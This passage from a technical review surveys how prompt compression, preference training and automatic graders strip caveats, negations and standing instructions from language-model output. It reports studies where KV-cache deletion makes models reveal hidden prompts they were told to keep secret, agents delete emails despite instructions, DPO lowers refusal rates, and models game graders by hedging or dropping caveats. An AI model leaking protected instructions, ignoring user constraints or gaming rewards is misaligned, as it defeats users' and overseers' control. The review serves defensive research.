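The missing text affected the final answers. Hu and colleagues took texts compressed by Beaver, put back the missing paragraph, and removed at least as much other text. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 29 to 34 percentage points on three datasets. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gained nothing on one dataset when it received both necessary paragraphs, but gained 8.8 points on a harder one.

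This repair relied on knowing in advance which paragraph was needed. An automatic version, in which a classifier chose up to three sentences to restore, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4.7 points on one dataset. Adding random sentences raised it by 2.0 points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Lost conditions

*KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of conditions directly but didn't test any surprisal-based compressors. Its 4,102 cases include 1,364 in which one necessary fact holds only under a stated condition and another passage says it doesn't hold otherwise. The people and places are fictional, so a model can't fill gaps from memory. A language model judged whether the compressed text still supported each required fact, and its judgements agreed with human ones 93% of the time.

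| Compressor | Type | Condition kept | All required facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP (extractive) | Trained sentence selector | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| EXIT | Trained sentence selector | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| BRIEF-Pro | Trained summariser | 61.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General model asked to compress | 50.1% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model asked to compress | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General model asked to compress | 85.2% | 71.2% |

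These losses occurred even though the source texts averaged only about 2,500 tokens. The general models had also received explicit instructions to keep qualifying conditions, along with examples of doing so. However, the outputs were 12 to 27 times shorter than the originals.

A larger budget helped capable models most. Across the whole benchmark, raising the allowed length from half to twice the default increased complete preservation by an average of 32.8 points for the three strongest general models and 3.9 points for the three weakest.

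Stronger models' failures may also be harder to notice. Man and colleagues examined 991 cases in which four sizes of Gemma 4 all lost at least one required fact. The smallest model lost exactly one in 15.8% of these cases, and the largest in 61.0%. A reader might distrust a summary with several obvious gaps but accept one that lacks only "unless your oncologist prescribes it".

Another part of the benchmark supports some views on a topic with several paragraphs and others with a single sentence, much as a leaflet might mention a danger only once. On science topics, Gemma 4 31B kept every view in 69.9% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 45.5%.

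### Lost instructions

To see how general the inbox result was, Wang and colleagues tested 15 standing instructions in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. For each setting, they took 50 contexts of about 100,000 tokens each and added each instruction to the first user message, which gave 750 cases.

The compressors kept 17% of the instructions on average. The trained classifier, LLMLingua-2, kept almost none, as did a rule that retained only the five latest turns. The other compressors were summarising models, and none of the methods used surprisal. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on longer contexts, where it kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the setting and the prompt.

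Compressors kept real instructions slightly more often. Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from people's requests for software changes, and the best compressor kept 28.6% of them. Agents sometimes repeated these constraints as they worked, which gave the compressor more than one chance to keep them.

Users can raise the odds that an instruction survives compression, though not by enough. In tool-using sessions with one summariser, calling an instruction important raised its survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0%. Instructions near the end of the context usually survived more often than those at the start. Compressing earlier also helps, but it means compressing more often. Some summarisers kept about 90% of instructions in tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens.

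An agent may also ignore an instruction that remains in the summary. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 13 of the 100 sessions where the user repeated the instruction after the summary.

### Rules in place of surprisal

A compressor can also follow fixed rules about language, so a developer can see exactly which words it will protect. Two recent designs both protect negations but differ widely in how they treat other qualifying words.

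*Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Chokshi, 2026) treats hedges as filler. The compressor deletes phrases such as "I was wondering if you could" and words such as "somewhat". At stronger settings, it also removes verbs such as "could" and "should", but it never removes "not", "no" or "never".

That protection isn't enough for a dosing instruction. The compressor deletes a standard list of common words, including "only" and "once", so "take methotrexate only once a week" would become "take methotrexate week". The strongest setting keeps only a few classes of word, so it would also delete "unless".

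Deleting the hedging phrases also saved almost no tokens. Across 1,242 prompts, it cut the token count by 0.96%, while tidying spaces and punctuation alone cut it by 0.90%. Many of the phrases are just polite, so removing them from a request is usually harmless. Chokshi used general similarity measures to compare GPT-4o-mini's answers to the original and compressed prompts, and such measures could easily fail to detect one missing qualification.

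Ma and colleagues started with 42 linguistic rules and used language models to edit and combine them into compression programs. They selected the programs that best preserved accuracy on reading and memory questions. The program for light compression, which keeps about two-thirds of the words, gives numbers the highest score of any word class. It also gives extra weight to negations and to words that signal cause or time.

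The protection weakened as compression increased. The programs that shortened text by a factor of up to four kept the rule for preserving negations, but the one that shortened it by a factor of six dropped it. No program at any compression level kept the separate rule for preserving verbs such as "may" and "must". This is probably because the selection process rewarded correct answers to questions and gave no separate credit for keeping a caveat.

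The six-times program keeps a sentence only if it comes first or contains a question word, a question mark or a colon. It then removes adverbial clauses, including those that begin with "unless". If the first step kept the methotrexate instruction, the program would shorten it to roughly "not take methotrexate daily", without the exception for cancer patients.

Keeping negations didn't clearly improve accuracy. In 56 comparisons with the strongest of seven other compressors, the rule-based programs were significantly worse in nine and significantly better in none. The other 47 were inconclusive. Ma and colleagues didn't count how many negations or hedges each compressor lost.

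### Deleting stored attention states

A similar problem can arise even when the text stays the same. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that it can attend to earlier tokens without processing them again. Some systems delete part of this cache to save memory. They choose what to delete based on attention, position or properties of the stored values rather than likelihood.

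In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five deletion methods on two open models. They gave each model a hidden prompt that began with a ban on revealing its instructions and then set a task. As they deleted more of the cache, the models generally kept doing the task well but began to reveal the prompt. Several methods had deleted a much larger share of the ban than of the task.

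When Chen and colleagues put the ban last, task performance declined much sooner. Testing only the task in the original order would have missed the failure of the safety instruction.

### Protecting what must survive

The simplest remedy is to protect certain words from deletion. In the hand-compressed example, reserving two of the six places for "not" and "unless" gives "Do not methotrexate daily unless oncologist". It reads badly, but it no longer recommends a daily dose. Digits need the same protection, and so do their units, because "mg" may be predictable after "15" and therefore be dropped.

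Chen and colleagues found that exempting selected words from deletion improved compliance with the ban at the same level of compression, with little effect on the task. That result concerns the KV cache, so it is only indirect evidence about surprisal-based compressors. A list of exempt words also can't protect a condition that nobody thought to include.

A safer option is to leave whole passages uncompressed. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (Sen, Kumar and Pradhan, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on the user's device shortens a message before sending it to a larger one. The system first applies rules that detect drug doses, certain drug names and phrases such as "chest pain", and it sends any matching message unchanged.

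The evidence for these rules is thin. All 20 medical prompts in the test bypassed compression because the researchers had already labelled them as medical. The rules themselves caught only one message, a consumer complaint with medical content. The test therefore doesn't show how many dangerous messages the rules would miss.

Storing instructions separately has the best evidence. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a list, which the system then added to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. In a two-choice test, where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. But the small model read only user messages, so it would miss a warning in a leaflet or in one of the assistant's earlier answers.

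A balanced budget deletes the same share of each instruction, so the deletions aren't concentrated in one of them. If a 1,000-token prompt contains a 50-token ban and the compressor keeps the 300 best-scoring tokens, it could remove the whole ban. Keeping 30% of each instruction would leave 15 tokens of the ban. Chen and colleagues report that balancing deletions in this way reduced leaks with little loss in task performance. The 15 tokens could still lack the word "not", so a balanced budget works best when such words are also protected from deletion.

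The last safeguard is to check the compressed text against a list of required facts. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SemanticZip*, propose storing exact numbers, negations and refusals unchanged and compressing only low-risk material. When it is unclear whether a fact is low-risk, they recommend protecting it. To measure what survives, they ask a language model to reconstruct the facts from the compressed text alone.

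In their pilot, concise prose preserved 96% of the critical facts and saved 19% of the tokens. A terse code of abbreviations saved 47% but preserved only 79% of the facts. The pilot used five cases that the researchers wrote themselves, and it didn't test protected storage and compression together.

A high average retention rate isn't enough for a medical instruction. Suppose the methotrexate answer has five required facts: the drug, the disease, the dose, the weekly schedule and the ban on daily use. If compression keeps each fact 95% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps all five only 77% of the time. The check should therefore require every critical fact and restore the original passage if any is missing, though a model doing the check may also overlook an omission.

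## Hedges and refusals in preference training

Preference training changes a model's probabilities, unlike filters, samplers and compressors. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to make the model more likely to write the kind judged better. If this training makes warnings or refusals less probable, every later step that favours probable text becomes more likely to drop them.

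### How a reward model works

Raters compare two answers to a prompt $x$ and choose the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would choose the first answer:

$$P(y^+ \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

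When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include either answer's likelihood under the language model.

Likelihood enters at the next step, when developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started:

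$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. As noted earlier, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a rare kind of answer needs a bigger reward to become common. Suppose every answer with a warning scores $\Delta$ more than every answer without one. If 5% of the original model's answers have a warning, $\Delta$ must reach $\beta\log 19$, or about $2.94\beta$, for half of the trained model's answers to have one. If the original share is 40%, about $0.41\beta$ is enough.

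### Do reward models favour common words?

A reward model may inherit a bias toward familiar text from the language model it is built on. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested this on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer (about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others). They repeated this for the "best" and "worst" thing ever, then checked whether words more common in English scored higher.

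Pleasant words are also common, which could explain such a pattern, so they repeated the analysis, controlling for each word's emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten models scored common words significantly higher.

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The effect remained after the control, but in only two models for the "best" question. It also concerns overall frequency, not probability in context. For the same kind of question, the tokens with the highest log-probabilities in chat models tended to be words like "The" and "A", whereas some reward models ranked "love" and "freedom" highest.

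Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers can't show how a reward model treats a warning inside a paragraph. In their results, even "depends" and "impossible", which amount to a hedge and a refusal, scored well as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question.

Two other results, neither about caveats, support the idea that reward models inherit some preferences from their base language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values that reward models favour to differences in their base models' log-probabilities. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

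### Lower scores for hedged answers

The evidence of a penalty for hedging is more direct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, including school maths and general knowledge. They compared plain answers ("The answer is…") with the same answers after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For questions that a reward model is capable of judging, they argue that the scores should follow this order:

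$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

A hedge should lower a correct answer's score, because it makes the answer less useful, but never below the score of a wrong answer. It should also raise a wrong answer's score.

The reward models' scores departed from this order for both correct and wrong answers. When the correct answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one.

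These results show a bias against hedges, but they don't show that low likelihood causes it. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is a stock phrase, and most of its tokens are probably easy to predict after the first few. The reward models may instead have learned the bias from raters' choices, although the preference data that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched shows no clear preference for confident wording. Refusals don't seem to stand out in such data either, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal did little to separate chosen from rejected responses.

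Fein and colleagues also measured how rewards relate to likelihood in 4,800 chat responses. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more likely a response was under that model than under the others, then correlated this with the reward. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. Correlations with individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. The measure compares models with one another, so it mostly captures the style of a particular model and could miss a general preference for predictable text.

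### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the reward from it. Fein and colleagues reduced the hedging penalty by editing this vector, without retraining the reward model:

1. Run the reward model on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and record the final vector for each.
2. Average the hedged vectors, average the plain ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scale the result to length 1 and call it $\mathbf{p}$. It points in the direction that separates hedged answers from plain ones.
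3. For each new answer with vector $\mathbf{h}$, remove the part that lies along this direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

4. Calculate the reward from $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$.

The edit reduced the bias in all five models. The reward models still scored plain answers above hedged ones when they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, but they now scored hedged answers higher when they couldn't, which is roughly what a user would want. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

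A related experiment suggests that the strength of the edit needs tuning for each model. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured how well the label with the highest reward matched the reward model's accuracy. Completely removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

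The hedge in the main test applies to the whole answer. A caveat such as "unless your oncologist prescribes it" limits an answer without expressing doubt, and the edit may have no effect on it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It follows from the ideal result above. If the trained model's probabilities are the original ones multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled, then solving for the reward gives

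$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

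The average is over the preference pairs. The first ratio measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. A larger $\beta$ increases the effect of a given change in the ratios, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into the probability of the rater's choice.

This implicit reward depends on the relative change in a text's probability, not on how likely the text is. An unusual warning whose probability rises from 1% to 3% gets the same reward as a stock warning whose probability rises from 20% to 60%, because both probabilities have tripled.

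The loss has a different weakness, in that it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −20 to −25 while that of the rejected answer falls from −22 to −40. The log-ratios are then −5 and −18. The value inside $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1.3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.241 even though the chosen answer has become about 148 times less probable.

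### How training on refusals can reduce refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which is harmless if they mean much the same thing, but the paper shows that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

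A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model gives each token a fixed vector and scores it by multiplying that vector with another that represents the context. DPO shifts the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose that each vector is a single number, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The direction is then 2 − 3 = −1, away from both negative words. After a step of 0.5, the probabilities change as follows (the starting values are invented):

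| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | −1.0 | 70% | 45% |
| Never | 3 | −1.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Yes | −2 | +1.0 | 10% | 47% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. A classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a general reward model ranked them. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, with no attempt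 to keep them helpful.

Pairs of refusals weren't the only cause. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. What the two sets have in common is that the responses in each pair are similar. To measure this, the researchers add up the model's internal vectors at every position in the chosen response to get $H^+$, do the same for the rejected response to get $H^-$, and calculate

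$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. On a general preference dataset, the chosen response's probability fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict how much the probability fell.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

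DPO could also make warnings less likely. For example, if two answers both say to take methotrexate weekly and never daily, and a rater prefers one for its tone, DPO might lower the probability of both answers. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only refusals.

### Later tests

The refusal result dates from 2024 and comes from two small models. Later work confirms that displacement is common, but it doesn't always reduce refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models of around 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow instructions, then applied DPO with an existing safety dataset. The chosen responses became much less probable in Gemma-2, the model for which they plot likelihoods. Yet across the eight models, DPO produced some of the strongest resistance to harmful requests, and the models refused harmless requests more often.

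The models' starting points may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues began with models that usually refused, so most of their pairs contained two refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with models that had no earlier safety training and took their pairs from a fixed dataset, which probably had more contrast between safe and unsafe responses. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method adds a penalty when the probability of either response moves away from its original value. Models trained with it were about as safe as those trained with DPO and made fewer needless refusals.

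Displacement also occurs outside DPO. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers often rose only slightly or fell. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the effect is worse when wrong answers resemble correct ones or when the model gives the wrong answers a low probability. Both studies concern correct answers to problems, not refusals.

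Discarding 95% of the data is a serious drawback, and some researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the pairs that DPO handles badly. For these pairs, they make small random changes to the model's weights, check whether each change makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and combine the results into an update. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss instead. Its test of displacement used summaries of Reddit posts, where refusals are rare.

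Developers often choose pairs with a clear gap in quality. For the safety data in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored several responses to each prompt from 1 to 5. The developers paired the best response with the worst and kept only pairs in which the best scored above 3 and the gap was at least 1. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a similar pair of filters. These rules should remove many near-identical pairs, but two refusals with scores of 5 and 4 would still pass the LLM-jp-4 filter. A safer rule would also drop pairs in which both responses refuse. During training, developers can track the probability of the chosen refusals, since it may collapse even while the loss improves. They also need to measure refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model may refuse too few of the harmful ones or too many of the harmless ones.

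### Hedging as a way to game a grader

Low scores for hedges are sometimes justified, because a model that hedges everything avoids being plainly wrong but gives answers of little use. The ideal order of scores discourages this by ranking a right answer lower when it is hedged. Suppose the rewards are 1 for a plain right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, 0.3 for a hedged wrong answer and 0 for a plain wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns an average of $p$ from plain answers and $0.8p + 0.3(1-p)$ from hedged ones, so hedging earns more only when $p$ is below 0.6. If plain answers score higher whether they are right or wrong, as they tended to in the five reward models, hedging always lowers the average reward, however unsure the model is. Rewards that always favor hedged answers would encourage the model to hedge even when it is certain.

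*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats hedging as a form of gaming in a system that trains a model to describe images. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image, and counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite statement. The system then applies a second penalty to the reward $R$:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\big(-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

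Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the caption's length. The constant $c$ sets how severe the penalty is. If $c$ were 0.1, each hedge beyond the allowance would multiply the reward by about 0.905, and three would cut it by 26%.

The first check seems reasonable for captions, because the judge can compare the doubt with the image. The second penalty counts hedging phrases whether or not the doubt is justified. This could be dangerous in medical advice, where a patient's message often leaves several diagnoses open and an honest answer may need more hedges than the penalty allows. Grading such answers would require information about which doubts are justified, such as a doctor's list of the facts missing from the message.

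### When fixing one bias creates another

Correcting one fault in a reward model can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and penalized each token to stop it from writing long answers. They compared four training runs with the strongest penalty to four with no penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
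|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues say the shift is unsurprising, because hedges add words and reward models already score confident answers higher. A length penalty may therefore remove caveats, even though it doesn't refer to caveats or likelihood.

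They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a real fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere. Such a test measures the reward model on existing text, but the harm appears in the new text a model writes after training on the altered reward. None of 30 published works on correcting these biases reported enough information to rule out that the problem had just moved.

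*One Bias After Another* shares several authors with this study. When Lamparth and colleagues used its editing method to remove length bias and then picked the best of several answers, results improved with four of the five reward models and worsened with the other. They didn't repeat this for the hedging direction, so it is still unknown how editing that direction would affect a model trained with the corrected rewards.

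They advise using the corrected reward to train two different starting models, or at least to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For a medical chatbot, it would make sense to also measure the share of necessary warnings the model keeps and how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests.

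## Automatic graders that favour familiar or confident wording

Few developers can pay people to check every answer for accuracy, confidence and missing warnings, so they use automatic graders. They use the grades to help decide which model to release, which of several answers to show a user and sometimes what to train the next model on. A grader that marks down unusual or hedged wording can therefore cause a caveat to be lost even if every earlier step kept it.

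### Grades that are probabilities

Before LLM judges became common, some widely used graders scored text by its likelihood under a language model. The simplest such score is perplexity under a model such as GPT-2. A variant hides each word in turn and measures how well a model predicts it from the words on both sides.

BARTScore, introduced in 2021, uses a model that reads one text and writes another. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a text $y$ after the model has read a text $x$:

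$$\mathrm{BARTScore}(x \to y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in $y$. If $x$ is a leaflet and $y$ is a summary of it, the score measures faithfulness to the leaflet. If $x$ is a reference summary written by a person, it measures precision. Recall reverses this, so the model reads the candidate summary and predicts the reference.

A summary that says "daily" where the leaflet says "weekly" should get a lower faithfulness score, but averaging over all the tokens reduces the effect of the error, as it does in perplexity.

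### Inserting known errors

A stress test shows which errors a metric misses. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used this procedure:

1. Compute a metric's average score on texts that people wrote.
2. Insert one type of error into all of them, such as cutting off the end.
3. Compute the average again. The metric fails if the damaged texts don't score lower.

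Perplexity rated a random string of stock phrases as better than real text. The researchers strung together the ten most frequent four-word sequences from a set of Wikipedia articles in random order. GPT-2 gave this nonsense a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs (lower is better).

The precision and faithfulness versions of BARTScore failed a test in which the researchers cut off the end of a text. The recall version passed that test, probably because the full reference is harder to predict from a shortened summary. But it failed other tests, including one that changed the order of sentences.

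Likelihood metrics also favoured text from the model that computed them. The smallest GPT-2 assigned a perplexity of 21.1 to its own text and 24.4 to the largest GPT-2's text (lower is better). A bigger model from another family reversed the order, assigning them 24.2 and 17.2 respectively.

Such a test is easy to pass, because any fall in the average counts. The size of the fall also matters, and Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) report it in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. They studied BLEURT, a metric that doesn't use likelihood and is trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. They also trained a version called NegBLEURT on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, many of which differed by a negation. The table shows how far each metric's score fell after different errors.

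| Inserted error | BLEURT | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| All letters in lower case | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Misspelled word | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |

BLEURT penalised missing capital letters more than a wrong number. Extra training largely fixed its handling of negation, but the resulting model, NegBLEURT, still penalised a spelling mistake three times as heavily as a wrong number. A grader trained to detect negation may therefore still miss a changed dose.

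Deviyani and Diaz (2025) found in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* that a metric's reliability depends on the text it scores. They damaged translations and speech transcripts, for example by dropping a random word, and counted how often each metric scored the original higher. Every translation metric's accuracy varied significantly with the system that produced the translation, and so did the ranking of the metrics. A metric's good average accuracy on news articles is therefore weak evidence that it will score dosing instructions accurately.

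Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested the same idea with LLM judges, including three GPT-5.6 models, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They changed one sentence in a Wikipedia passage and had each judge rate how similar in meaning the two versions were, from 0 to 100. All seven judges lowered their scores most for a negation, less for a changed name and least for swapping "and" with "or".

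The judges deducted less as the passage grew. In 19-sentence passages with a negated middle sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave scores close to 100, whereas deducting only that sentence's share of the passage would give about 95. This resembles the dilution caused by averaging log-probabilities, although the judges weren't doing that. They were rating similarity, not safety, and a judge asked specifically about errors might respond differently.

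Newer test kits automate such edits. *BabelJudge* (2026) alters numbers, removes names, shuffles or drops sentences and adds repetition, using rules that work in many languages. It would change "15 mg" to another amount, but none of its five edits would turn "weekly" into "daily".

### Measuring likelihood bias in a judge

An LLM judge can grade an answer without computing its probability, so researchers look for likelihood bias in its grades. They compare these with human grades, because likely text may also be better and deserve a higher grade.

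Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, define two quantities for each text $t$:

$$\mathrm{LS}(t) = \log P(t \mid \text{input, task}), \qquad \mathrm{US}(t) = \text{judge's score} - \text{human score}$$

They first rescale the two sets of scores to have the same mean and range. They then measure the bias as the rank correlation between LS and US over all the texts. A value of 1 means that the judge overrates likely texts and underrates unlikely ones as consistently as possible, and 0 means there is no such pattern.

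Suppose four answers have log-probabilities of −20, −30, −40 and −60. People score them 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 3.5, 5, 3 and 4.5. The judge's scores minus people's scores are +0.5, +1, −1 and −0.5, which gives a bias of 0.6. The judge gave the least likely answer a high score, but half a point lower than people did.

Ohi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges of sentences that describe a set of facts. To correct the bias, they rescaled LS and US to run from −1 to 1 and chose the eight training examples with the largest $|\mathrm{LS}+\mathrm{US}|$, which favours examples where both values are extreme in the same direction. They added these examples, with their human scores, to the judge's prompt. The "before" figures come from prompts with eight random examples.

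| Criterion | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The correction also raised GPT-3.5's overall correlation with human scores from 0.48 to 0.58, so it didn't reduce the bias by making the grades random. Still, most of the bias remained.

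Two details weaken the result. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead. Also, because LS is a summed log-probability, some of the measured bias may be a preference for short sentences.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4's grades for news summaries. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15 under a GPT-3 model, compared with 5.34 for those it rated 5. For expert raters, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36.

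Part of that gap could arise because GPT-4 gave top marks more sparingly than the experts did, which would make its top group more extreme in many respects. The results for the source articles are harder to explain that way. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 8.32, and those it rated 5 came from articles averaging 6.51. The experts' ratings showed almost no such difference (7.67 and 7.63). A summary of an unusual drug leaflet might therefore lose marks because the leaflet is unusual.

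### Familiar text and a judge's own text

Judge models also tend to favour their own answers, and likelihood could explain why, since a model usually assigns high likelihood to its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judge models with people on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 picked the same answer as people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

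The researchers couldn't compute perplexity under GPT-4, so they used open models as judges. Most of these models chose the lower-perplexity answer more often than people did. For most of them, the pattern was about the same whether or not the model had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship.

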